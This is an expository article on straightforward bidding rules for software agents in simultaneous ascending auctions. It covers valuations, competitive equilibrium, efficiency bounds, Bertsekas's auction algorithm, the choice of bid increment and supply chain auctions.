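# Simple bidding rules for software agents in multi-item ascending auctions, compared with strategic equilibrium analysis

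## Bidding agents in auctions for several items: the background

A simultaneous ascending auction sells several related items in separate auctions that run at the same time. Prices rise as bidders compete, and the auctions close together once bidding has stopped in all of them. Governments sell radio spectrum this way, and buyers on online marketplaces face much the same situation when several auctions they care about are open at once. A bidding agent is a program that bids for its owner. The owner supplies the values of the items, and the program decides in each round where to bid and how much.

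Suppose an agent is buying two connecting flights for a traveller, and each flight is sold in a separate auction. The pair is worth $300 to the traveller, and either flight alone is worth nothing. Bids rise in steps of $10. Partway through, the agent holds the high bid on the first flight at $120, and a rival holds the high bid on the second at $140. Bidding $150 on the second flight would bring the total to $270, so it looks sensible. But the rival then answers every bid until the agent would have to offer $190, for a total of $310. If the agent stops there and nobody outbids it on the first flight, the traveller pays $120 for a useless ticket. If it bids $190 and wins, the traveller loses only $10, but the rival may well bid again. The agent has to choose without knowing who the rival is or how high the rival will go.

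### The rules of the auction

The format dates from 1994, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, began to auction radio licences. Teytelboym et al. (2021), in *Discovering Auctions*, trace the design to the economists Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, working with Preston McAfee, John McMillan and the FCC's Evan Kwerel. Some bidders wanted a national network and others a few local licences, and many valued a licence differently depending on which others they could get. If the licences had been sold one after another, bidders would have had to guess the prices of those still to come. Switzerland sold spectrum sequentially in 2000. According to Brown University's *Spectrum Auctions* (2025), a set of lecture notes, two identical blocks sold for 121 million and 134 million francs, and a third block, about twice the size of either, then sold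 for 55 million.

The FCC still uses a format derived from the 1994 design. Its Auction 113 opened on 2 June 2026 with seventeen qualified bidders (Winslow, *FCC Raises $3.5 Billion in AWS-3 Wireless Auction*, 2026). It closed three weeks later, after seven bidders had won 200 licences for about $3.57 billion (FCC, *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes*, 2026). In agriculture, *Analysis of Supply Information, Code Bidding, and Efficiency* (2026) treats India's digital market, eNAM, as a long series of simultaneous ascending auctions.

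Wellman, Osepayshvili and colleagues (2008), in *Bidding Strategies for Simultaneous Ascending Auctions*, use a generic version of the simultaneous ascending auction that leaves out the special rules of any one market. Each item has its own auction, and bidding goes in rounds. An item's current price is the highest bid so far, or zero if nobody has bid, and the highest bidder is the provisional winner. A new bid must reach the ask price, which is the current price plus a fixed bid increment (one unit, in their version). In each round an agent may bid in any number of the auctions. If several bids on an item reach the ask price, the highest one stands, and ties are broken at random. The bidders see the new prices and provisional winners before the next round. When a round has no new valid bids on any item, all the auctions close and each provisional winner pays its last bid.

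During bidding, a bidder learns only an auction's price quote, which consists of the current price, the price needed to win, and whether the bidder is winning. Bids are binding, so a provisional winner can avoid buying the item only if someone else bids higher. *Self-Confirming Price Prediction for Bidding in Simultaneous Ascending Auctions* (2012) points out that no item is finally sold until all of them are, so an agent cannot wait to find out whether it has won one item before it bids on another.

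Suppose two agents each want one of two items, A and B. Agent 1 values A at 20 and B at 14, and agent 2 values A at 18 and B at 8. Whenever an agent is not winning anything, it bids the ask price on the item that would give it the larger gain. Both agents first bid 1 on A, and agent 2 wins the tie. They then outbid each other on A, one unit at a time, until agent 2 holds it at 7. Agent 1 could now have A for 8, a gain of 12, or B for 1, a gain of 13, so it bids on B. Neither agent bids in the next round, and both auctions close.

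Real auctions add further rules. Under the FCC's activity rule, a bidder that bids for little early in the auction is limited in how much it can bid for later, which stops bidders from waiting and watching. An agent for such a market must therefore also manage its eligibility to bid, which the generic version leaves out. Auction 113 also had no provisional winners. Under the FCC's *Auction 113 Technical Guide* (2025), a bidder indicates each round whether it still wants a licence at that round's prices. Bidding stops when no licence has excess demand, as the law firm Phillips Lytle (2026) explains. The guide also provides for a very simple bidding agent. A bidder willing to pay up to $1,800 for a licence that opens at $1,000 can enter that limit once, and the FCC's system keeps bidding on its behalf as the price rises.

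### Values and surplus

An agent's valuation assigns a value v(X) to every set X of items it might end up with. An agent that wins X has a surplus of v(X) minus the total price of the items in X; a seller's surplus is its receipts minus its costs. If the traveller's two flights are priced at $120 and $150, buying both gives a surplus of $30, while buying only the first gives a surplus of −$120.

The table gives five valuations of two items, with the set that yields the highest surplus when A costs 15 and B costs 18.

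| Valuation | A alone | B alone | A and B | Best set at prices 15 and 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 20 | 30 | 50 | A and B (surplus 17) |
| Single-unit demand | 20 | 30 | 30 | B (surplus 12) |
| Substitutes | 20 | 30 | 40 | B (surplus 12) |
| Complements | 20 | 30 | 80 | A and B (surplus 47) |
| Perfect complements | 0 | 0 | 80 | A and B (surplus 47) |

With additive values, a set is worth the sum of its items' values. An agent with single-unit demand wants only one item, so a set is worth as much as the best item in it. Complements are worth more together than separately, and perfect complements, like the two flights, are worth nothing separately.

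The word "substitutes" has two senses. In Brown University's notes, items are substitutes whenever a combined set is worth no more than the sum of its parts. Wellman and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which items are substitutes if raising the price of one never lowers the agent's demand for another. Additive values and single-unit demand both meet this stricter definition, but perfect complements do not. If the price of A in the last row rises from 15 to 65, the pair costs 83, and the agent gives up B as well, although B still costs 18.

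The definitions coincide for two items but can differ for three. Suppose an agent has a computing job that it can run in two slots on a slow machine, A and B, or in one slot on a fast machine, C. Either slow slot alone is worth 10, the two together are worth 20, and the fast slot is worth 15. The agent cannot split the job across machines, so a set with slots on both is worth only as much as the better machine's slots alone. No set is worth more than the sum of its parts. At prices of 2, 2 and 3 for A, B and C, the agent does best with A and B, for a surplus of 16. If the price of A rises to 7, that surplus falls to 11, while C alone gives 12. The agent now wants C and no longer wants B, even though B's price has not changed.

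An agent that bids on items separately may win only part of the bundle it needs, which is known as the exposure problem. The agent with the computing job cannot rule this out, because it may be the provisional winner of B when A becomes too expensive. An agent bidding for substitutes in the strict sense can manage its bids so that it never holds the high bid on more than it wants at current prices. Wellman and colleagues observe that any departure from strict substitutes brings some risk of exposure.

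### Equilibrium in prices and equilibrium in strategies

Economists use "equilibrium" for both prices and strategies. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices and an allocation at which every agent gets what it most wants at those prices and supply meets demand. The short run above ended in a competitive equilibrium. At prices of 7 for A and 1 for B, agent 2 gains 11 from A and would gain only 7 from B. Agent 1 gains 13 from B and could do no better with A. The outcome also has the highest possible total value, 32 against 28 for the reverse assignment, even though agent 1 valued A more than agent 2 did. *Decentralized Supply Chain Formation* (Walsh and Wellman, 2003) studies networks of firms that buy inputs in some auctions and sell their output in others. In its model, a competitive equilibrium allocation is always efficient in this sense.

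Prices at which demand matches supply do not always exist. In an example from Wellman and colleagues, one agent would pay up to 20 for either of two items and has no use for a second, while another would pay up to 30 for the pair and nothing for a single item. Demand can match supply only if the second agent takes both. But the first agent stays out only if each item costs at least 20, so the pair would cost at least 40, which is more than the second agent will pay.

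Equilibrium in strategies concerns whole bidding plans. A dominant strategy is best for an agent whatever the others do. In a sealed-bid auction for one item where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidding one's true value is dominant. Honest bidding comes close to being dominant in an open ascending auction for one item, but Brown University's *SAAs (Before the EPIC Auction Design Recipe)* (2025) gives a counterexample. A bidder with a value of $50 faces a rival who will go up to $1,000 if the bidder bids before the price reaches $10, and who otherwise quits at $10. The bidder does better to hold back than to bid honestly from the start.

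In an ex post equilibrium, each agent's strategy is best whatever the others' values are, provided the others follow their own equilibrium strategies. The peculiar rival is therefore not a counterexample, because it does not follow the honest strategy. Honest bidding in an ascending auction for one item is an ex post equilibrium, except that an agent may gain less than one bid increment by deviating. The same notes extend this result to several ascending auctions run in parallel when agents have additive values, again up to a small error.

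Bayes-Nash equilibrium is a weaker condition than ex post equilibrium. Each agent's strategy must be best on average, given its private information and its beliefs about the others' values, provided the others follow their strategies. Suppose two bidders submit sealed bids for one item, the winner pays its own bid, and each believes the other's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. In equilibrium each bids half its value, so a bidder with a value of 80 bids 40. If the other's value turned out to be 20, the other would have bid 10, and the first bidder would have done better to bid 11. Bidding half is therefore best on average but not for every value the other bidder might have, which makes this a Bayes-Nash equilibrium but not an ex post one.

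Prices are in competitive equilibrium when each agent is content with its purchases at those prices. The agents' strategies may still not be in any of these equilibria, because an agent might have done better by bidding differently and facing other prices. Brown University's notes give an example (the values here are ten times theirs). Bidder 1 values either of two items at 20 and the pair at 30; bidder 2 values either at 10 and needs only one. Prices of 10 and 10, with both items going to bidder 1, form a competitive equilibrium in which bidder 1's surplus is 10. If bidder 1 had bid on only one item, bidder 2 would have taken the other, both prices would have stayed near zero, and bidder 1's surplus would have been close to 20. Economists call bidding on fewer items to keep prices low demand reduction, and Teytelboym et al. note that bidders who want more than one unit almost always have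 some incentive to do it.

### Myopic, locally informed and memoryless rules

Walsh and Wellman call a bidding rule myopic if it uses only the information in current price quotes and does not forecast later prices. Their rules also respect what they call the locality of information, meaning that an agent needs no knowledge of the other agents in the system. We can call such rules "locally informed". Each agent knows its own costs and values, the items it trades in, and the rules of the auctions for those items. In their stylised car industry, for example, an assembler that buys metalwork from a job shop can see the price rise without knowing that a transmission factory also wants the shop's time.

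Wellman and colleagues use "local" in a different sense, for a strategy that picks its bids from the current state of the auctions and ignores earlier bidding. "Memoryless" is a less confusing name. The restriction rules out agents that infer rivals' values from the way prices have moved, and agents that punish rivals for earlier bids. Wellman and colleagues acknowledge that this is a real limitation, but accept it because letting strategies depend on bidding history would greatly increase the number of possible strategies.

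Every myopic rule is memoryless because it uses only current quotes, but some memoryless rules also use forecasts. Suppose the traveller's agent starts with a forecast that the two flights will close at $130 and $190. In each round it assumes that each flight will cost either the forecast or the price it would now have to pay, whichever is higher. The forecast total of $320 exceeds $300, so the agent never bids and can't end up with only one ticket. A myopic agent would bid, because the opening prices are near zero. The forecasting agent's rule is still memoryless because it uses nothing from earlier rounds. It is also locally informed if the forecast comes from closing prices in past sales of the same two flights, but not if it comes from beliefs about what other travellers are willing to pay.

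Anyone designing a bidding agent or an auction has to assume something about how agents behave, because, as Walsh and Wellman point out, no conclusion about the outcome is possible otherwise. One approach is to assume that agents follow a simple rule and study what happens. The usual choice is straightforward bidding, in which an agent bids each round on the set of items with the highest surplus at current prices, as if the auction were about to end. *Optimal strategy against straightforward bidding in clock auctions* (2025) describes it as the default way to model bidders in the literature. The other approach is to assume that every agent bids as well as it can against the rest, and to solve for a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. Walsh and Wellman took the first approach because equilibrium analysis of their supply chains was beyond the methods of the time. Five years later, Wellman and colleagues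 still found no usable equilibrium solution for simultaneous ascending auctions, and instead simulated a chosen set of rules against one another.

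## Writing the bidding rule for a buyer, and when it allocates the items well

To bid straightforwardly, an agent first has to decide what each item would cost it if the auction were about to end. Wellman and colleagues call this the item's perceived price. For an item the agent is winning, the perceived price is the current price, since the agent will pay that much if nobody bids again. For any other item it is the current price plus the bid increment, since the agent cannot win the item with a lower bid. Writing p(j) for the current price of item j and ε for the increment, the perceived price ρ(j) is

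ρ(j) = p(j) if the agent is winning item j,

ρ(j) = p(j) + ε if it is not.

In each round the agent takes four steps.

1. Read the price quotes and work out ρ(j) for every item.
2. Find the set X with the highest surplus, which is v(X) minus the sum of ρ(j) over the items in X.
3. If several sets tie, take the smallest. If that leaves a tie, prefer lower-numbered items.
4. Bid p(j) + ε on each item in X that the agent is not already winning. If there is no such item, do nothing.

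The empty set is a candidate in step 2, with a surplus of zero. It is also the smallest set, so an agent that can at best break even does not bid.

Wellman and colleagues describe their way of breaking ties as somewhat arbitrary and expect that others would do as well. But a designer should at least break ties the same way every time. Suppose an agent wants only one item and tosses a coin whenever two are equally good. It bids on good 2 and becomes the provisional winner. In the next round good 1 still offers the same surplus, the coin comes up the other way, and the agent bids on good 1 as well. It may now have to pay for both. An agent that always prefers good 1 in a tie avoids this because it would have bid on good 1 from the start.

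The same four steps work for more elaborate rules. Wellman and colleagues treat straightforward bidding as one of a family of rules that differ only in how they compute ρ, so a designer can later use a price forecast for ρ without changing the rest of the program.

### What the agent has to know and compute

The agent needs only its own valuation, the increment and the price quotes. Bansal and Garg (2000), in *On Simultaneous Online Auctions with Partial Substitutes*, saw this as a reason for auction websites to supply such agents to their customers. Each seller could keep running its own auction, and sellers of similar items would only have to agree on common opening and closing times. The agents also don't need to synchronize their bids. Wellman, Walsh and colleagues (2001), in *Auction Protocols for Decentralized Scheduling*, put no limit on how long an agent may take to compute and send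 a bid.

Step 2 takes the most work, because m items form 2^m sets. Milgrom (2000), in *Putting Auction Theory to Work*, counted 4,095 possible sets of licences in a planned FCC sale of only twelve. A computer can go through that many in an instant, but forty items form about a trillion sets. Somebody also has to supply a value for each set. In Milgrom's example, a bidder for power stations has to investigate the condition of each plant, the water available for cooling, zoning and labour contracts. Faster computers do little to reduce that work, so a bidder may study only a few sets in full. Its agent can still follow the rule, but it will choose the best of those few.

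Many valuations have enough structure to make the search easy. An agent with single-unit demand does one subtraction per item and picks the largest result. An agent with additive values can decide on each item separately. In the 2001 paper, Wellman and colleagues consider factory customers who each need a certain number of one-hour slots before a deadline. An agent for such a customer can take the cheapest slots that are early enough, repeating this for each deadline if the job is worth more when finished sooner.

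If the items are substitutes in the strict sense, the agent can also find its best set at current prices without comparing every possible set. *The English Auction with Differentiated Commodities* (Gul and Stacchetti, 2000) uses the "single improvement property", under which an agent whose set is not the best at current prices can improve it by adding one item, dropping one item, or swapping one for another. Gul and Stacchetti had shown in a companion paper that this property is equivalent to the substitutes condition as long as extra items never reduce the agent's value. The agent can therefore start from any set and keep making such improvements until none remains. With forty items, it has at most 440 changes to check at each step.

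This search can fail when items are complements. The traveller's agent in the earlier example starts with no flights. Adding either flight alone would leave the traveller worse off, so the agent stops there, even when the pair is worth more than its price. For some valuations, nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best set. One example is the Steiner tree problem, in which an agent buys network links to connect a given group of cities as cheaply as possible.

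### A run with three buyers

Three buyers, A, B and C, compete for two goods, and each wants only one. A values good 1 at 10 and good 2 at 7, B values them at 9 and 4, and C at 6 and 5. Prices start at zero and rise in increments of 1. For simplicity, the buyers take turns in the repeating order A, B, C, and a buyer that is currently winning a good skips its turn. A buyer that is indifferent between the two goods bids on good 1.

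| Bid | Buyer | Surplus from good 1 at its ask price | Surplus from good 2 at its ask price | Action | Good 1 afterwards | Good 2 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 9 | 6 | bids 1 on good 1 | A at 1 | no bid |
| 2 | B | 7 | 3 | bids 2 on good 1 | B at 2 | no bid |
| 3 | C | 3 | 4 | bids 1 on good 2 | B at 2 | C at 1 |
| 4 | A | 7 | 5 | bids 3 on good 1 | A at 3 | C at 1 |
| 5 | B | 5 | 2 | bids 4 on good 1 | B at 4 | C at 1 |
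| 6 | A | 5 | 5 | bids 5 on good 1 | A at 5 | C at 1 |
| 7 | B | 3 | 2 | bids 6 on good 1 | B at 6 | C at 1 |
| 8 | A | 3 | 5 | bids 2 on good 2 | B at 6 | A at 2 |
| 9 | C | −1 | 2 | bids 3 on good 2 | B at 6 | C at 3 |
| 10 | A | 3 | 3 | bids 7 on good 1 | A at 7 | C at 3 |
| 11 | B | 1 | 0 | bids 8 on good 1 | B at 8 | C at 3 |
| 12 | A | 1 | 3 | bids 4 on good 2 | B at 8 | A at 4 |
| – | C | −3 | 0 | does not bid | B at 8 | A at 4 |

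B wins good 1 at 8 and A wins good 2 at 4. This assignment has the highest total value, 9 + 7 = 16. The next best gives good 1 to A and good 2 to C, for 15. A values both goods more than anyone else does, but good 2 is a reasonable alternative to good 1 for A and hardly one for B. The buyers reach this assignment by responding only to prices, without telling anyone their values.

The final prices are not quite a competitive equilibrium. C would gain 1 from buying good 2 at its price of 4, but it would have to bid 5 to get it, and then it would gain nothing. The lowest competitive equilibrium prices are 8 for good 1 and 5 for good 2. Good 2 has to cost at least 5, or C will want it. Good 1 then has to cost at least 8, because A values it at 3 more than good 2 and would otherwise prefer it.

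The order of moves affects the outcome a little. If A always moved first among the buyers not winning anything, the same two buyers would win the same goods, but for prices of exactly 8 and 5.

### Why the outcome is close to the best possible

When bidding stops, no buyer wants to make another bid. If s(i) is the surplus of buyer i, and v(i, j) is its value for good j, then for every good j

s(i) ≥ v(i, j) − p(j) − ε.

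The right-hand side is what buyer i would gain from buying good j at its ask price. A buyer that won another good preferred that good to good j when it last bid, and the price of good j has not fallen since. A buyer that won nothing has a surplus of zero, and it would have bid on good j if that had offered a gain. In the run above, the surpluses are 3 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C.

Each buyer is therefore within one increment of its best choice at the final prices, and these small errors can be added up. Take any other assignment, for instance the one with the highest total value. Write down the inequality for each buyer, with j as the good that buyer would receive in the other assignment. (A buyer that would receive nothing has a surplus of at least zero anyway.) On the left, the sum is the total value V of the actual outcome minus the prices of the goods sold. On the right, it is the total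 value V′ of the other assignment, minus the prices of the goods it hands out, minus at most k increments, where k is the smaller of the number of goods and the number of buyers. An unsold good has a price of zero, so the prices subtracted on the right cannot exceed those on the left. It follows that

V ≥ V′ − kε.

With two goods and an increment of 1, the rule could have lost at most 2 in the run above, and it lost nothing. Bansal and Garg proved a bound of this form, with the number of items in place of k. They compared the auction's assignment with the best one, split the differences into chains and closed loops of buyers, and added up the inequalities along each. Their version includes reserve prices by treating each seller as a bidder for its own item.

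The bounds for single-unit demand are usually stated in a weaker form, which Wellman and colleagues give in their 2001 paper. Each final price is within k increments of the lowest competitive equilibrium price, a result they take from *Multi-Item Auctions* (Demange, Gale and Sotomayor, 1986). The total value is within k(1 + k) increments of the optimum. This second bound is looser because the proof derives it from the price errors. Up to k goods may each have a price that is wrong by as much as k increments, and each good adds one more increment because buyers compare goods at ask prices. For the three-buyer run, the bound allows a loss of up to 6.

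The difference hardly matters for two goods, but Bansal and Garg were concerned with websites that run thousands of auctions at once. Suppose 1,000 items go on sale to at least as many buyers, with an increment of 10 cents. The looser bound allows a loss of about $100,000, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. Bansal and Garg's bound is one increment per item, however many items there are, so it allows a loss of $100.

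Unlike losses in value, price errors can build up from one good to the next. Bansal and Garg explain the final prices by following chains of underbidders. In the run, B won good 1 after beating A, its last rival there, and A won good 2 after beating C, who won nothing. C's value of 5 for good 2 supports that good's price, and A's willingness to switch goods keeps the price of good 1 3 higher. If C valued good 2 slightly more, both equilibrium prices would rise by the same amount. In an actual auction, each link in the chain can be off by about an increment, so longer chains leave more room for error. Bansal and Garg calculate the largest possible gap between an item's prices in two runs with the same bidders as two increments multiplied by the number of items on sale.

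The rule can lose some value even when each buyer wants only one item. In an example from the 2001 paper, a factory has three time slots with reserve prices of $4, $3 and $3. One customer has a job worth $6 that must run in slot 1 or slot 2. Another has a job worth $7 that can run in any of the three. The increment is $1. The second customer may bid first and take slot 2 for $3, though slot 3 would have suited it equally well. Slot 2 would now cost the first customer $4, the same as slot 1, so it may bid on slot 1, and then bidding stops. The factory has sold a slot it values at $4 and kept one it values at $3, which wastes $1. Wellman and colleagues note that the auction can miss equilibrium in this way at any positive increment.

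All of these bounds assume that every buyer follows the rule, whether or not it could gain by doing something else.

### Buyers who want several items

The adding-up argument requires only that, when bidding stops, each agent holds the best set of items available to it at perceived prices. If so, the total value is within one increment per item of the optimum, whether or not each buyer wants only one good.

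When values are additive, the items are allocated well because the auctions are independent. Brown University's *SAAs (After the EPIC Auction Design Recipe)* (2025) covers this case. An ascending auction for one item gives it to a bidder whose value is within an increment of the highest, so running k such auctions side by side loses at most k increments of total value compared with the best allocation.

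Suppose the items are substitutes and a rival outbids an agent on one of several items it is winning. The perceived price of the lost item rises, but the perceived prices of the other items the agent is winning stay the same, since a provisional winner's price changes only when someone outbids it. By the definition of substitutes, a higher price for the lost item does not reduce the agent's demand for the others. The agent therefore still wants every item it is still winning and only has to decide which items to add. This remains true until bidding stops, so the agent is never committed to an item it would rather give up.

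An example from Gul and Stacchetti is a good test. Agent 1 values good a at 8, good b at 9 and the pair at 12. Agent 2 values them at 6, 8 and 14. The agents take turns, starting with agent 1, and the bid increment is 1. Each first bids on both goods, which leaves agent 2 winning each at 2. Agent 1 then wants only one good and bids on whichever is the better buy. It bids 3 on b, then 3 on a, then 5 on b, and agent 2 outbids it by 1 each time. When agent 1 next bids 5 on a, agent 2 would have to pay 6 to win a back. Adding a to b is worth exactly 6 to agent 2, so it stops. Agent 1 gets a and agent 2 gets b, for the highest possible total value, 16. The final prices, 5 for a and 6 for b, are each one increment below the lowest competitive equilibrium prices.

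The general result grew out of a 1982 study by the economists Alexander Kelso and Vincent Crawford of firms competing to hire workers, where each firm may hire several. Gul and Stacchetti point out that the model also describes an auction, with firms as buyers and workers as goods. Kelso and Crawford introduced the substitutes condition, which they called gross substitutes, and showed that it guarantees a competitive equilibrium. Milgrom later applied the condition to the FCC's auctions. Bansal and Garg summarise the result as saying that straightforward bidding for substitutes leads to a competitive equilibrium and maximises total value, up to an error proportional to the increment. They objected that Milgrom's version needs every bidder to be present from the start and to bid in every round, which is demanding for online shoppers. Their own results allow buyers to arrive late or sit out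 some rounds, but cover only buyers who want a single item.

Gul and Stacchetti also designed an auction for substitutes that ends at exactly the lowest competitive equilibrium prices. A central auctioneer asks every agent which sets of goods it would be happy with at the current prices, works out which goods are in excess demand, and raises only those prices. Identifying these goods takes some care even when there are only two, because a good can be in excess demand when only one agent insists on having it. Straightforward bidding in separate auctions is slightly less accurate but needs no central auctioneer.

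The argument fails for complements because it relies on the agent still wanting everything it holds. The traveller's agent, left with one useless ticket, has a surplus of −$120, while buying nothing would have given it zero. Its inequality therefore fails by $120 however small the increment, and summing the inequalities over all buyers no longer limits the loss.

Smaller increments can't fix the rule when items are complements. If every agent ended up within an increment of its best choice as increments shrank, prices would have to approach a competitive equilibrium, which may not exist with complements. Wellman and colleagues (2001) cite a proof by Milgrom that a single complementarity is enough to prevent one from existing. They also show that even when equilibrium prices exist, the auction may end arbitrarily far from them.

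### Where the rule came from

In 1979, the applied mathematician Dimitri Bertsekas proposed a very similar procedure, though not for an actual market. He wanted a method that many processors could run in parallel to match n people with n objects so that the total benefit is as large as possible. *The Auction Algorithm for Assignment and Other Network Flow Problems* (Bertsekas, 1990) explains the procedure by first describing a version that fails. In that version, each object has a price, and an unassigned person takes the object with the highest net benefit, which is its benefit minus its price. The person then raises that object's price by the difference between its net benefit and that of the second-best object. This can fail when three people compete for two equally good objects and a worthless third one. The two good objects offer the same net benefit, so the price doesn't rise, and two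 of the people can keep taking the same object from each other forever at a price of zero.

The remedy, copied from real auctions, was to make every bid raise the price by at least a fixed amount ε. A person can then end up with an object worse than the best one, but by at most ε, which Bertsekas calls being "almost happy". The procedure always finishes, because an object that keeps attracting bids eventually becomes too expensive to be anyone's favourite. The total benefit of the final assignment is within nε of the best possible.

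A straightforward bidder offers only the minimum each time, and a bidding agent should do the same rather than copy Bertsekas's bids exactly. In the three-buyer example, A begins with a margin of 3 between the goods, so in Bertsekas's algorithm it would open with a bid of 4 on good 1. The larger bid saves rounds, but if no other buyer turned up, A would pay 4 for something it could have had for 1. This does no harm in a computation, where nobody pays the prices, but a bidder in an auction has to pay.

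Demange and colleagues brought the idea into auction theory in 1986. They assumed that each bidder wants at most one item and described two auctions, one that reaches the lowest competitive equilibrium prices exactly and one that comes as close to them as desired. The rule in this section, that each bidder bids on the item whose value most exceeds its current price, comes from the approximate auction. Gul and Stacchetti later extended the exact version to substitutes. They note that Demange and colleagues did not consider whether bidders might behave strategically during the auction.

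Wellman and colleagues attribute the name "straightforward bidding" to Milgrom and list "myopic best response" and "myoptimal" among the other names in use. *Dynamics of multidimensional Simple Clock Auctions* (Zeroual, Akian and colleagues, 2025) still uses essentially the same definition.

### Choosing the increment

The auctioneer normally sets the increment, and the agent has to accept it. But an organisation that builds its own market, say to share out computing time among its departments, has to choose one. A larger increment ends the auction sooner but makes the outcome less accurate. The next table shows the results of the three-buyer run with five different increments and everything else unchanged.

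| Increment | Number of bids | Winner of good 1 | Winner of good 2 | Total value | Largest possible loss (kε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27 | B at 8.5 | A at 5 | 16 | 1 |
| 1 | 12 | B at 8 | A at 4 | 16 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | B at 8 | A at 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | A at 9 | C at 3 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | B at 8 | C at 4 | 14 | 8 |

With an increment of 4, the auction ends after three bids, and A gets nothing although it values both goods more than anyone else. The increment has priced A out, because B and C hold the goods at 8 and 4 and A would have to bid 12 or 8. In all five runs, the actual loss is well below the largest possible loss.

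When prices start at zero and every bid is the minimum, the number of bids is the sum of the final prices divided by the increment, so it is easy to estimate how many bids a given level of accuracy requires. If 1,000 items sell for about $50 each, an increment of $1 means about 50,000 bids and a guaranteed loss of no more than $1,000. An increment of 10 cents means about 500,000 bids and a guaranteed loss of no more than $100. Wellman and colleagues argue in their 2001 paper that sending bids takes up most of the running time, because a single-item auction requires almost no computation. Software agents on a fast network, unlike human bidders, can send half a million messages without much difficulty, and Bansal and Garg accordingly suggest that such agents can use a very small increment.

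If all values are whole numbers, the loss is also a whole number, so a loss guaranteed to be below 1 must be zero. In the three-buyer example, any increment below one half therefore guarantees an optimal allocation. Bertsekas uses the same reasoning to show that the auction algorithm finds an exact solution when ε is below 1/n.

An auction with very small increments is slowest when several buyers want the same few goods about equally. Bertsekas (1992), in *Auction Algorithms for Network Flow Problems*, calls the result a price war, a long series of tiny price rises that changes nothing except the prices. The remedy is to solve the problem several times, starting with a large increment ε to find rough prices quickly. Each later run starts from the previous run's prices and uses an ε 4 to 10 times smaller, until ε is small enough. The basic algorithm's running time tends to grow in proportion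 to the largest benefit divided by ε. With this scaling and whole-number benefits, the worst-case running time grows only with the logarithm of the largest benefit.

This method works unchanged in a market that exists only inside a computer, but not in an auction with binding bids, where buyers would be committed to their purchases after the first run. The operator could make bids in the early runs nonbinding, but buyers who knew that would have little reason to bid honestly in them.

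Zeroual and colleagues studied a clock auction, in which the auctioneer raises the price of every category of goods that is in excess demand. In their model, one bidder asks for the same bundle throughout, and the others bid straightforwardly and regard the goods as substitutes. They proved that the prices settle on a single path as the increments go to zero, which gives some assurance that shrinking the increment leads to a stable result. But even with a fine increment, a slight change in the starting prices can make the payoff of the bidder with the fixed bundle jump.

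## Writing the rule for agents that buy inputs and sell a product

The buyers in the earlier examples wanted items for their own use. A manufacturer's agent buys inputs in some auctions and sells a product in another, so the most it should pay for its inputs depends on a selling price it does not yet know. Its inputs are also perfect complements, so the guarantees for substitutes do not apply. Walsh and Wellman wrote a myopic, locally informed rule for this kind of agent, worked out what the rule can guarantee, and simulated it on six small supply chains.

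Penya-Alba (2014), in *Approximate algorithms for decentralized Supply Chain Formation*, gives a simple example of such a market. Dave would pay $7 for a cake. Carol can bake one at a cost of $3, but she needs flour and eggs. Alice can supply flour for $1 and Bob for $2, and Eve can supply eggs for $1. Carol should buy from Alice and Eve, which creates a value of $7 − $3 − $1 − $1 = $2, but nobody in the market knows all of these numbers.

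### Goods, producers and consumers

Walsh and Wellman describe a supply chain as a network of goods and agents. Each consumer wants one unit of one good and may value some goods more than others. Each producer can make one unit of one good and needs all of its inputs to do so. Its production cost covers its own work but not what it pays for inputs. No good can be an input to itself, either directly or through other goods.

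A producer is active if it sells its output. An allocation is feasible if every active producer has all its inputs and, for each good, the number of units bought equals the number sold. The value of an allocation is what the consumers' purchases are worth to them minus the production costs of the active producers, because payments between agents cancel out.

A feasible allocation can still contain a producer that has bought inputs but sold nothing. Walsh and Wellman call this a dead end. The producer has to pay for inputs it cannot use, and its suppliers have spent money making them.

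The best-known earlier method for this problem was the Contract Net protocol. The customer asks possible suppliers for quotes, they ask their own suppliers, and so on. The agents then settle contracts in the opposite direction, each taking the cheapest bid. This works in the cake market, but it can fail when two agents need the same scarce input. In Walsh and Wellman's "greedy-bad" example below, a consumer would pay $15 for good 6.

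| Producer | Inputs | Output | Production cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | none | good 1 | $5 |
| P2 | none | good 2 | $1 |
| P3 | none | good 3 | $1 |
| P4 | none | good 4 | $1 |
| P5 | goods 1 and 2 | good 5 | $0 |
| P6 | goods 2, 3 and 4 | good 5 | $0 |
| P7 | goods 4 and 5 | good 6 | $0 |

P7 needs good 5, which P6 can make from inputs costing $3 and P5 from inputs costing $6. If P7 takes the cheaper bid, P6 uses up the only unit of good 4, which P7 also needs, so P7 cannot make anything. The consumer gets nothing, although buying good 5 from P5 would have created a value of 15 − 5 − 1 − 1 = $8.

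Prices can reveal this conflict. If P6 and P7 both bid for good 4, its price rises, and P6 must charge more for good 5. Eventually P5 becomes the cheaper supplier. At prices of 5, 1, 0, 6, 7 and 14 for goods 1 to 6, for instance, P6 can only break even, and the chain through P5 is a competitive equilibrium.

### An auction with several buyers and sellers

Each good has its own auction, which takes offers from both buyers and sellers. Suppose buyers offer 12, 10 and 6 for one unit each, and sellers ask for 15, 11 and 8. The auction ranks all the offers together, from highest to lowest: 15, 12, 11, 10, 8, 6. If there are M units for sale, the price is the (M+1)st offer on this list. With three units for sale, that is the fourth offer, so the price is 10. The buyer who offered 12 and the seller who asked for 8 trade at that price. (The paper says that the buyers at 12 and 10 trade with the sellers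 at 15 and 11, but this contradicts its own rule, since neither of those sellers would accept 10.)

The auction also quotes an ask price, which is the Mth highest offer, here 11. A losing buyer has to offer about that much to get a unit. The buyer who offered 10 cannot trade, because the next cheapest seller wants 11. In the single-seller auctions described earlier, the ask price was always one increment above the current price, but here the gap can be much wider. Each quote also includes the number of units the bidder is winning, which the bidder may not be able to work out from the price alone when several offers are tied.

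Each new buy offer must exceed the agent's last one by at least δb, and each new sell offer must exceed its last one by at least δs. Auctions often require buyers to raise their offers, but it is unusual to require this of sellers, who normally compete by cutting prices. Walsh and Wellman apply the rule to both sides so that quoted prices never fall. A producer can then judge its costs more accurately than if input prices moved both up and down.

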